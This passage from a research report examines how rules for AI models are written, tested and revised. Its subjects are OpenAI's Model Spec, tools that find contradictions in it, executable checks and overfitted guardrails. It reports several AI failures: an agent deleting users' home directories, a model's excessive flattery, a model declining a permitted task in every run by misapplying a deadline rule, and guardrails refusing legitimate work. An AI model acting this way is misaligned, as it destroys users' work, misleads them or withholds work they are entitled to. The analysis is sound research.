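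### Prose rules and executable checks

The check on skill counts was the clearest success in the replay. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 added the new skill but left one or two counts wrong in all three runs. In two runs with the check, it rejected the agent's first attempt to commit and printed the wrong lines with the correct number, and the agent then fixed them. In a third run, the agent declined the task before trying to commit. Excluding that run, the difference between three failures in three runs and none in two is only suggestive (one-sided p = 0.10).

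The prose rule that agents should expect most mechanical tasks to take one to five minutes had no measurable effect on time estimates. Sonnet 4.5, the only older model that did the task, estimated at least twice the actual time in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it.

These two results can't be compared fairly because the failures are so different. A program can count skills before it accepts a commit, but nobody knows how long a task will take until it is over. The em-dash case allows a fairer comparison, since the same repository had both a written ban and a check. The older models wrote two em-dashes despite the ban. The check caught the one it could have caught, and the other ended up in a committed letter. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger project, ContextCov, in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

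Written rules can still have a strong effect, and one spoiled part of the experiment. It required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was close. The replayed repositories came from earlier dates, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked urgent. Sonnet 5.5 therefore declined the time-estimate task in all six runs. A check would have needed someone to define "non-essential" in code, whereas the model could apply the written rule to a task the rule's author had never considered, and here it did so wrongly.

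Executable checks also make consistent mistakes. One check blocked dangerous commands by looking for certain text. It stopped 13 of 19 attempts to delete folders with `rm -rf` and all four attempts to overwrite shared history. But it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed `git reset --hard` when the agent put another option after `git`. Another automated fix, a timer that synchronized the repository in the background, temporarily set aside unsaved edits 197 times and sometimes caused conflicts while an agent was working.

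A prose rule that the model no longer needs may still affect unrelated work, as the deadline rule did, while an unneeded check does little harm unless it raises false alarms. Three clean replays might therefore justify dropping a rule about quoting old decisions, but not the check that protects unsaved notes, because a single missed case there could permanently destroy work.

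## Proposed changes to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave with everyone who uses them, whereas a rule file affects one project and its owner can delete a bad rule the next day. OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. In 2025 the company experimented with having a model draft the revisions. Outside researchers have also built programs that search the Spec for defects before they cause harm.

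### What the Model Spec contains

The Spec is mainly for people to read, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). Employees use it to plan training and tests, and outsiders can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended. It usually describes behavior that OpenAI expects its models to reach within three months, so current models don't always comply.

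The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's goals, such as preventing serious harm. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue these goals on their own initiative. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. For example, a hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request that the model make fun of them overrides a lower-level rule against abuse.

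The order of the five levels dates from September 2025 and is given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The rule counts in the table come from *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which splits the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Rules |
|---|---|---|
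| Root | nobody | 190 |
| System | neither developers nor users | 15 |
| Developer | developers who build products on the model, but not users | 5 |
| User | developers and users, by explicit instruction | 87 |
| Guideline | developers and users, even by implication | 108 |

Truthfulness is a user-level default, so a model should depart from it only when explicitly instructed, for example when a user asks it to argue a false position. Tone is a guideline, so a model can adopt the tone a user seems to want.

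OpenAI describes the rules that nobody outside the company can override as a relatively small set, but Xie and colleagues count 205 such rules out of 405, just over half. That count includes permissions, so not all 205 restrict the model.

### How a revision starts

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams approve the final text. OpenAI names four things that usually prompt a revision:

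- public feedback about unclear text or about what the models do
- problems that staff notice during development and testing, including rules that reasonable people read differently
- changes in OpenAI's behavior or safety policies
- new capabilities and products, such as agents or versions for teenagers

A mismatch between a model's behavior and the Spec can't alone show which of the two is wrong. If training has taught the model to act against the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behavior or the Spec. Along with the March account, it published Model Spec Evals to help find mismatches. These test scenarios cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples.

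OpenAI also removes rules from the Model Spec. An earlier version advised models to show their work before answering questions that require calculation. By March 2026, OpenAI considered this advice unnecessary because newer models learn the habit during training. The August 2026 version dropped outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering, probably including this advice.

### What a thousand people preferred

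"Collective alignment" is OpenAI's name for gathering many people's views on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to turn such views into changes to the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. All could read English, and OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. Every prompt came with four answers: three that OpenAI generated to represent different opinions about how to respond, and one that GPT-4o wrote. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

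OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers by how well they followed the text. OpenAI calls this setup the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. They agreed often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

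If agreement means putting two of the four answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time, and at 80% the ranker orders about one pair in five differently from a participant. Some of these mismatches must come from participants disagreeing with each other, which no single Spec could fix. Whether 80% is close to the best possible score depends on how often two participants agreed.

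The evidence here is a preference, which is weaker than an incident or a complaint from real use. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so problems that those prompts didn't raise could not lead to a proposal.

### Two ways to draft a change

OpenAI tried two procedures for turning the largest gaps into new text. The fully automated loop works as follows:

1. A reasoning model examines cases where the ranker and the participants disagree, along with the participants' explanations.
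2. It drafts a change to the Spec that should bring the two closer.
3. The ranker ranks the answers again, this time under the changed text.
4. The loop keeps the draft if agreement with the participants rises.

OpenAI ran one version that gave the drafting model large batches of conversations, to help it spot broad patterns, and another that gave it one conversation at a time, to let it consider subtle points. The two versions produced largely the same proposals.

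In the human-first loop, a researcher read the participants' responses as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then classified each of the participants' written explanations as supporting the purpose of a change, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

The automated loop missed some things that a person noticed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the human-first loop is slow, and OpenAI expects it to work badly as the number of participants grows.

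Both loops also require guessing how far a preference extends. A participant who ranks a refusal to write a joke about a politician last may want the model to joke about politicians, to write any political content on request, or only to refuse more politely. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to be sure is to go back and ask people about the proposed change and its effects. It did not, so the participants never saw the final proposals. Asking would have been feasible, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior.

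### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which express an existing principle better, and changes of principle. It warned that proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The adopted changes were added to the Spec on September 12, 2025. OpenAI lists them among the clarifications to two sections, "Stay in bounds", on safety limits, and "Seek the truth together", on objectivity and honesty.

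The internal reviewers considered risks that the participants' rankings could not reveal. They asked, for example, whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI points out that someone comparing four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about political persuasion aimed at many people. Similarly, participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

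These are reasonable grounds for refusing a popular change. But they apply mostly to subjects where the public disagreed with the Spec, so public input was likely to have the most influence on wording and the least on the rules people objected to.

### One model as reader and judge

The automated loop depends on a single model's reading of the Spec, both to identify where the text seems to conflict with the public's views and to assess whether a proposed change has helped.

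Suppose participants prefer answers that correct a conspiracy theory politely, while the ranker puts blunter answers first. The Spec may call for bluntness, it may leave the matter open, or the ranker may have misread it. A person could ask the staff who wrote the passage what they meant, but the loop can only change the text, so it treats every disagreement as a defect in the text.

Here is an invented case with 10 prompts on conspiracy theories, each ranked by one participant, which gives 60 pairs of answers. The loop drafts a sentence about politeness. The table shows how many pairs each of two rankers puts in the same order as the participants:

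| Ranker | Current text | With the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Model B | 50 of 60 (83%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |

The loop would keep the sentence with model A as the ranker, but with model B it would have found a smaller problem and rejected the sentence. The sentence compensates for a tendency of model A and would make the Spec slightly worse for any reader who interprets it as model B does.

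The ranker can also hide gaps in the Spec. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affects how it reads the Spec. Where the text is vague, the ranker may favor whatever people tend to like. Agreement would then be high, and the loop would propose nothing, even though the Spec gives no guidance. Running the ranker without the Spec, or with some rules reversed, would test for this. If agreement stayed near 80%, most of it would come from the ranker's training rather than the text.

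OpenAI says it expects results to vary with the model that does the ranking. It used a model because drafting required hundreds of thousands of rankings, too many for the staff who know the text's intended meaning.

Models often disagree about whether an answer complies with the Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole Spec and asked them whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. (This group includes Anthropic researchers and is separate from the two Zhang groups in earlier sections.) Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when judges always agree, was 0.42.

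In one of the answers, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had requested. Claude considered this a violation because the Spec requires factual accuracy, but o3 accepted it because the curriculum contained nothing false. A loop that used Claude as its ranker might propose an exception for parents, while one that used o3 would propose no change. Judging compliance is a different task from ranking four answers, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they do suggest that a proposed rule should have to raise agreement under several rankers from different developers.

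### Searching for gaps with 300,000 dilemmas

Zhang and colleagues had collected these answers to find weak points in the Spec without waiting for an incident. They reasoned that models trained on an unclear specification receive inconsistent signals and will handle the same request differently.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three models turned 150,000 random pairs of these values into requests that a model can't answer without favoring one value over the other. The three models also wrote versions in which the user leans strongly to one side. In one request, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The researchers narrowed the more than 410,000 requests to about 300,000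 that differed enough from each other.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered every request. Claude 4 Opus helped score each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), once for each value in the pair. The disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

disagreement = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

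Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. For example, if five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on following the user's instructions, the standard deviation is about 2. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the 12 models.

To relate disagreement to the Spec, they drew 1,000 requests from each of three groups and had the three judges check whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

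| Requests | At least one OpenAI model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that high disagreement makes frequent violations 5 to 13 times as common, refers to the last column. The lower end compares 5.1% with 1.1%. The upper end comes from a finer breakdown of the OpenAI group, in which all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. Violations by at least one model rose less, from 23.9% to 82.1%, a factor of about 3.4.

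Zhang and colleagues focus on cases where all five models fail because these are more likely to reveal a fault in the Spec. If five models respond in quite different ways and every response breaks some rule, perhaps no response could follow all the rules. They give the example of requests for risky information, where answering may violate the safety rules and refusing may violate the rule to assume good intentions.

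Disagreement between models narrows the search for problems in the Model Spec, but it leaves a lot of work for people. All five OpenAI models failed on about 5% of the sampled requests that divided them. If the sample is representative, that is around 1,300 of the full set of 26,295, and someone would have to read them to separate contradictions in the spec from ordinary mistakes by the models. The count also depends heavily on how strictly answers are judged. If one objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most divisive requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

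The scenarios also show where the Spec needs more detail. When a user who felt in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges found all the answers compliant, so the Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones. The method doesn't draft new rules, but a person could draft one from this case.

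These results don't show how often such dilemmas arise in practice. Language models wrote the requests from random pairs of values, and real users may seldom ask anything similar. The kinds of answers a test allows also affect which values models seem to hold. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the models' choices in dilemmas, and found that how well the two matched depended heavily on whether the models could answer "depends". Zhang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by letting models answer freely, but they designed the requests to make a balanced answer difficult.

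### Disagreement as evidence of a defect

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues argued that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a defect in the Spec. Models may disagree because of differences in training or ability, even when the text is clear. And if all models resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing their responses won't reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the point about training. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often disagreed on biology requests, such as one for a synthetic biology study plan, which Opus refused. The researchers traced this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic ran with Opus, which is unrelated to how clearly a specification is written. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini disagreed strongly on about 10,000 requests, and the smaller model's weaker abilities could explain some of these disagreements. OpenAI also says that training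 can lag behind the Spec, so two of its models may reflect different versions of it.

In one example of a hidden defect, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because, under the Spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The Spec also includes an example in which a model helps plan a tobacco company without moralizing, though the comparison is debatable because such a business plan needn't contain false claims about health. If they are right, a search for disagreement alone would have missed the problem. They found it by also checking compliance, which works only if the judges don't share the models' habits.

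Despite the objection, disagreement among the models is a sensible way to choose which requests to read first, because all five failed far more often where they disagreed. But disagreement can't show that the text is at fault.

### Checking the text itself

Xie and colleagues proposed an alternative, VeriSpec, which looks for contradictions in the Spec without testing any model's behavior. It has three stages.

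The first extracts the rules. OpenAI had marked 279 passages in the Spec with short codes. Xie and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code to mark 126 more, for a total of 405 rules. VeriSpec records each rule's level of authority, the situation in which it applies, the behavior it requires, and the examples and exceptions that help interpret it.

Next, VeriSpec groups related rules, because checking every possible pair would take more than 80,000 comparisons, nearly all between unrelated rules. It sorts the rules into 45 topics, then combines small groups of related rules until it has 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. Each group contains rules of only one level, because the chain of command already settles conflicts between levels.

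Finally, a language model, Claude Opus 5, examines each group for contradictions. Two rules of the same level contradict each other if there is a situation *s* in which:

rule 1 applies to *s* ∧ rule 2 applies to *s* ∧ no answer satisfies both

To report a contradiction, Claude must describe a situation where two rules conflict, explain why both apply, and show that nothing else in the Spec resolves the conflict. Unlike the proofs from VEPA's verifier, Claude's argument is in English and may be wrong, so people have to check it.

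One contradiction arises when a user asks a model to edit code that contains a syntax error. A model transforming text must change only what the user asked it to change, but code meant to be run should typically have no syntax errors. Suppose the user asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. If the model fixes the error, it makes a change the user didn't request. If it doesn't, it returns code that won't run, and it can't mention the problem because the user wants only code.

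VeriSpec ran five times over the 32 groups and reported 13 different contradictions. Two reviewers examined each one and confirmed five. Xie and colleagues compared this with simpler methods that used the same model and the same number of runs:

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole Spec | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Single prompt with the whole Spec | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
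| One section at a time, original text | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| One section at a time, extracted rules | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, no justification required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Requiring a justification made the largest difference. Without it, the reviewers would have had to check 221 reports to find three real contradictions, and their time would have cost far more than running the model. The methods that used the whole Spec often missed an exception near the passages they reported. Section-by-section methods missed contradictions between distant parts of the document.

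The choice of reader model mattered less here than it might in OpenAI's loop, because GPT-6 Astra produced similar findings, though at a higher cost. But Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests. Xie and colleagues also had to replace names such as OpenAI and GPT with invented ones, because models often refused to analyze the Spec in depth when they recognized it as OpenAI's.

A few of the five contradictions look weaker than the one about code. In one, a parent describes putting a child at risk and then asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Under one rule, a model "may" follow norms of politeness to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and under another, it should not flatter users. The model doesn't have to use that permission, and an honest and kind answer would satisfy both rules, so this isn't a contradiction by Xie and colleagues' own definition. In another, a user asks for a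 fictional speech in favor of slavery. The Spec requires a clear condemnation in answers to questions about human rights violations, but a request for fiction may not be such a question.

The translation case is more convincing. A developer's program sends the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and wants only a translation that another program can process. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. OpenAI had clarified its guidance on false premises in the same August version. The new wording may have created or worsened the conflict, so a check like VeriSpec would be most useful before a revision takes effect.

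VeriSpec can't detect missing rules or harmful rules that are consistent with the others, and it doesn't draft repairs. Xie and colleagues say that the number of reported contradictions leveled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run, so a sixth might have produced more. They sent all five contradictions to the Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally.

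### The October 2026 revision and other companies' documents

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the version that VeriSpec had examined. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, protect people's agency, and show care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, according to its release note, which is reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

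Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. The new version adds a rule that a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, which addresses the kind of norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. But Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. OpenAI's own standard from March is that a good example should bring out a difficult conflict and take a clear position on it. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI counted sections such as "Love humanity" as style and cut them back, which may have removed more than OpenAI intended.

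Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish documents like the Model Spec, although little independent guidance exists for writing them. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's document, Claude's Constitution, as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Xie and colleagues believe VeriSpec could examine the Constitution too, but it may work less well there because it needs statements of what a model must do in a given situation, and a description of good character may yield fewer of these.

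Researchers have also used public input to write a constitution from scratch. Zhang and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that drew on input from 1,002 people and found that different groups prioritized conflicting values. OpenAI's 2025 study set such differences aside and focused on preferences its participants shared.

### What OpenAI changed after observed failures

OpenAI's release notes describe five updates to the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, but don't attribute any of them to a particular failure. The notes do show how the company responds to failures in other ways.

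In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week of releasing it, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, which mark possibly unacceptable material. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. Withdrawing it restored the earlier behavior without a new rule or a full diagnosis. This is often the safest response to a fault introduced by a recent change, but it can't fix a fault that every version shares.

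In autumn 2025, OpenAI changed a model before making the matching change to the Spec. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, with advice from mental health experts. On October 27, it extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting users' ties to other people. OpenAI said in its March account that much of the work on the Spec is putting existing decisions about behavior into simpler, more consistent language. In the automated loop, someone is supposed to change the text first, and the model's behavior then follows.

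Some failures occur even when the Spec already has a suitable rule. Xie and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a 2025 sycophancy problem (excessive flattery and agreement) as evidence that a model can depart from the Spec. Under the August 2026 version, the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", but on October 29 OpenAI still had to update a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it less flattering.

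Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' home directories in July 2026. OpenAI had already added a rule on side effects to the Spec in September 2025, which told agents to minimize irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. A program that compared these incidents with the Spec might have proposed another rule about deletion, much as the customer-service editor proposed a new rule when its agent ignored a clear instruction. OpenAI instead changed the model's instructions and added safeguards around it.

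In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already permit. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

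## When a proposed rule fits only past incidents

A newly drafted rule nearly always handles the incidents it came from, since its drafter had them at hand. It can still fail later, for five different reasons. It may include details of those incidents that had nothing to do with the harm. It may have been chosen over many other candidates because it happened to do well on a small number of cases. The incident log may leave out ordinary actions that the rule will block. The model, its tools or its users may change. Enforcing the rule may also keep evidence that it is unnecessary from appearing. A test that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

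### Accidental details

Every incident includes details that didn't matter, such as a folder's name or a customer's home town. A program that drafts a rule from one or two incidents has little basis for telling these details from the cause. OpenAI's o1 confused the two in its check for critical configuration files, which covered only the files it had been shown.

One remedy is to keep such details out of rules. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that writes safety lessons after each task an agent completes. The lessons must leave out task identifiers, exact examples and the benchmark's name. After 512 tasks, the researchers froze the lessons and tested the agent on 300 new tasks, 200 of them from four scenarios new to it. The agent caused an unsafe outcome in 7.7% of the 300 tasks, compared with 24.3% when it had only a fixed guard model. The lessons evidently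 carried over to new scenarios, but the researchers did not test a version that kept the details, so it is unclear how much removing them helped.

Removing details can also go too far. In the Windows accident, the cause was the link inside the folder, which would have looked like an unimportant detail. A simple check is to rename the folder or change the customer. If the rule then gives a different decision, it probably depends on something accidental.

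### The best of many candidates

Most of the programs in earlier sections draft many rules and keep those with the best scores. VEPA, for instance, examines up to 30 candidate sets in each update. Suppose a program drafts 30 rules, each of which gives the right decision 70% of the time, and tests them all on 20 cases. A single rule has about a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 right. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is:

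1 − (1 − 0.035)³⁰ = 0.66

So there is a two-in-three chance that the winner scores 90% or more, even though it will be right on only 70% of new cases. The effect is smaller in practice because real candidates resemble each other, and it would almost disappear with 200 test cases instead of 20. The search for a constitution in the simulated society was very vulnerable to this problem because it judged each candidate on two runs.

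*SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to estimate the role of luck. Its program alternates between training a small model and revising the written rules that guide the training. In one round, the program proposed 10 changes to the rules for simulated household tasks. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without each change and kept two of the changes. Both turned seven failures into successes, but the first also turned five successes into failures, and the second turned three. A useless change that altered as many outcomes would do at least as well as the first 39% of the time, and at least as well as the second 17% of the time. With 10 candidates, it would be no surprise if both were lucky. Li and colleagues say that their acceptance criteria are not significance tests.

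*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested a program that revises an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. When the program searched for revisions using the same 89 command-line tasks used for scoring, average success rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The researchers then let it search using 45 of the tasks, chose a version using 10 more, and ran the final test on the other 34. The average stayed at 63.2%. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4, and the third did not change.

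The paper attributes this to severe overfitting. But the program had gained only about two points on the tasks it searched, and choosing the best of five versions could produce a gain that size by luck, so the revisions may never have helped much anywhere. Giving the original agent five attempts at each task, and keeping any attempt that passed the task's own tests, raised success to 82.0%.

The paper also found that revision worked well on a set of unfamiliar games. Revising the harness separately for each game raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5. These revisions only had to work in the game where the agent had made its mistakes. Similarly, a rule in a file for one repository does little harm if it fits only that repository, whereas a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has to work for everyone.

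Testing a winning rule on data that wasn't used to select it can show whether it won by luck. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write rules for rewording legal search queries and test combinations of them on 100 queries for up to 500 steps. They then tested the best combination on 700 other queries. When the large model gpt-oss-120b wrote the rules, searches found 61.6% of the relevant cases on average, compared with 60.5% under three rules written by people. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B wrote them, the figure was 60.3%. The larger model's gain of about one point is modest, but selection on the 100 queries can't explain it because it was measured on the other 700.

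### Ordinary actions missing from the log

A log of failures omits the thousands of deletions, payments and emails that went well, so a rule that would have blocked them can still fit every failure in the log. AgentGuard drew its rules from failed runs, and agents that followed those rules refused some legitimate work in about a fifth of the test runs.

As the GPT-5.6 Sol example showed, false alarms can far outnumber real hazards when harm is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a rule catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of safe ones. These are the expected results for a million actions:

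| | Harmful actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The rule raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful action, and fewer than 1% of the actions it flags are harmful.

For a programmer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day, this means 10 false alarms a day and one real hazard every 10 days. That might be acceptable if each alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss, but not if it stops the work. Even catching every harmful action would barely improve precision, which would stay below 1%. For half of the flagged actions to be harmful, the rule could flag only about one in 10,500 safe actions.

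Published guardrails are often far from this level. Cheng and colleagues also trained their guard model on the agent's experience. On a separate benchmark, training raised the share of unsafe cases it caught from 72.8% to 75.5% and the share of safe cases it flagged from 10.4% to 11.7%, which they call a modest trade-off. But if only one case in 10,000 were unsafe, the trained guard would raise more than 1,500 false alarms for each unsafe case it caught, about 100 more than before training.

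### What a clean record is worth

Sometimes a rule makes no errors at all in testing. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is accurate for large n but too pessimistic for very small n, as this table shows:

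| Trials without an error | 3/n | Exact upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 13 | 23% | 21% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Three clean replays of an old failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. VEPA's evidence gate can open after 13 supporting labels, when an error rate of 21% is still possible. To show that a rule flags fewer than one safe action in 10,500, someone would have to run it on about 31,500 safe actions with no false alarms.

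The same calculation applies to the claim that a mistake has not come back. If an agent used to make the mistake once in 10,000 tasks, going the next 30,000 tasks without it shows only that the rate is no higher than before. Few teams have that many comparable tasks to check.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 10 tasks 30 times each does not give 300 independent trials of how the rule handles new tasks, because the rule may fail on an eleventh kind of task. If someone keeps editing the rule until it passes the same 300 cases, the formula no longer applies.

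### Changes to the model, the tools or the work

A rule can be right when it is written and wrong later. The rules from the public goods game still required players to contribute everything after the payoffs changed and contributing made the whole group worse off. Tools change in real deployments too. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) gave agents new tools, skills and fellow agents in stages, and found that these additions can make the original agents worse at tasks they used to handle.

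Improvements in the model can make a rule redundant. In *SkillCycle*, the written rules raised a small model's success rate on household tasks by 6.2 percentage points after the third round of training, but by only 1.2 points after the fourth. By then, the model's success rate without the rules was much higher than it had been a round earlier.

Li and colleagues also describe a rule that their program retired. For tasks that involved delivering two objects to the same place, the rule required the agent to count each delivered object once and never take it back. In one run with the rule, the agent put a tissue box on the coffee table and then immediately picked it up again. Across three sets of runs, the agent succeeded 9 times with the rule and 15 times without it, and did worse with the rule in every set.

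The rule had done well on a narrower measure, because it made the model more likely to choose some sensible individual actions. The program gave both kinds of evidence to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and told it to give more weight to the results of whole runs. DeepSeek recommended dropping the rule. The program deactivated it and archived its text.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks succeeded both with and without the rule. If all nine successes with the rule were on tasks that also succeeded without it, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, compared with about 15% if no task succeeded both ways. This case shows that a program can remove a bad rule, but not that training had made a good one obsolete, because it is unclear whether the rule had ever helped.

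Noticing that a rule is out of date seems harder than noticing that one is missing. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, had agents work out the hidden rules of a business program by editing records and observing the effects. For example, changing the quantity on an order line updated its total. The agents' notes described how the software behaved, not how the agents should act, but keeping such notes current is much the same problem as keeping behavioral rules current.

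The researchers changed one hidden rule, then added one, then switched off one about the order total. Agents built on three models all corrected their notes after the change and extended them after the addition, but none removed the switched-off rule from their notes. The three agents had made one, five and eight edits that would have triggered it if it were still active, and the total came back empty each time. All three had also read a list of active rules that no longer included it.

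Mishra and colleagues say that a changed or new rule produces a value the agent did not predict, which prompts it to look for a reason, but a missing effect gives it nothing to explain. Their program never compared what happened with what the notes predicted, so adding that comparison would be an obvious improvement.

Starting afresh would get rid of stale rules, but it would also discard useful notes. After the addition, agents that had kept their notes scored 8 to 28 points higher at predicting the software's behavior than agents that started afresh. They scored 3 to 10 points lower after the researchers switched off the rule.

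### Evidence that enforcement removes

If a guardrail blocks every deletion outside the workspace and a year passes without a lost file, the incident log can't show whether the guardrail is still needed. IRON could estimate how necessary a norm was only because some of its simulated cars disobeyed it.

A guardrail leaves a record of the actions it blocked, but someone still has to find out how many would have done harm, for example by running the blocked commands on a disposable copy of the files. A prose rule leaves less evidence, because a model that follows it never attempts the action.

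If a rule guards against minor harm, a team could let through a small random share of the actions it flags and compare the results. That would be reckless for a rule that protects someone's only copy of their photos, so such a rule may have to stay in force even when the evidence that it is still needed is weak.

### When rules accumulate

Rules that fail for any of these reasons pile up unless someone or something removes them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, measured the effect on a model that forecasts share prices. The model saw a 20-day price chart for one of five large technology companies and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five days. It wrote rules from its results for 2013 to 2016, and the researchers tested it on 2017:

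| Treatment of the rules | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% |
| Keep every rule | 46.3% |
| Score rules and rewrite them | 51.1% |
| Full curation loop | 56.5% |

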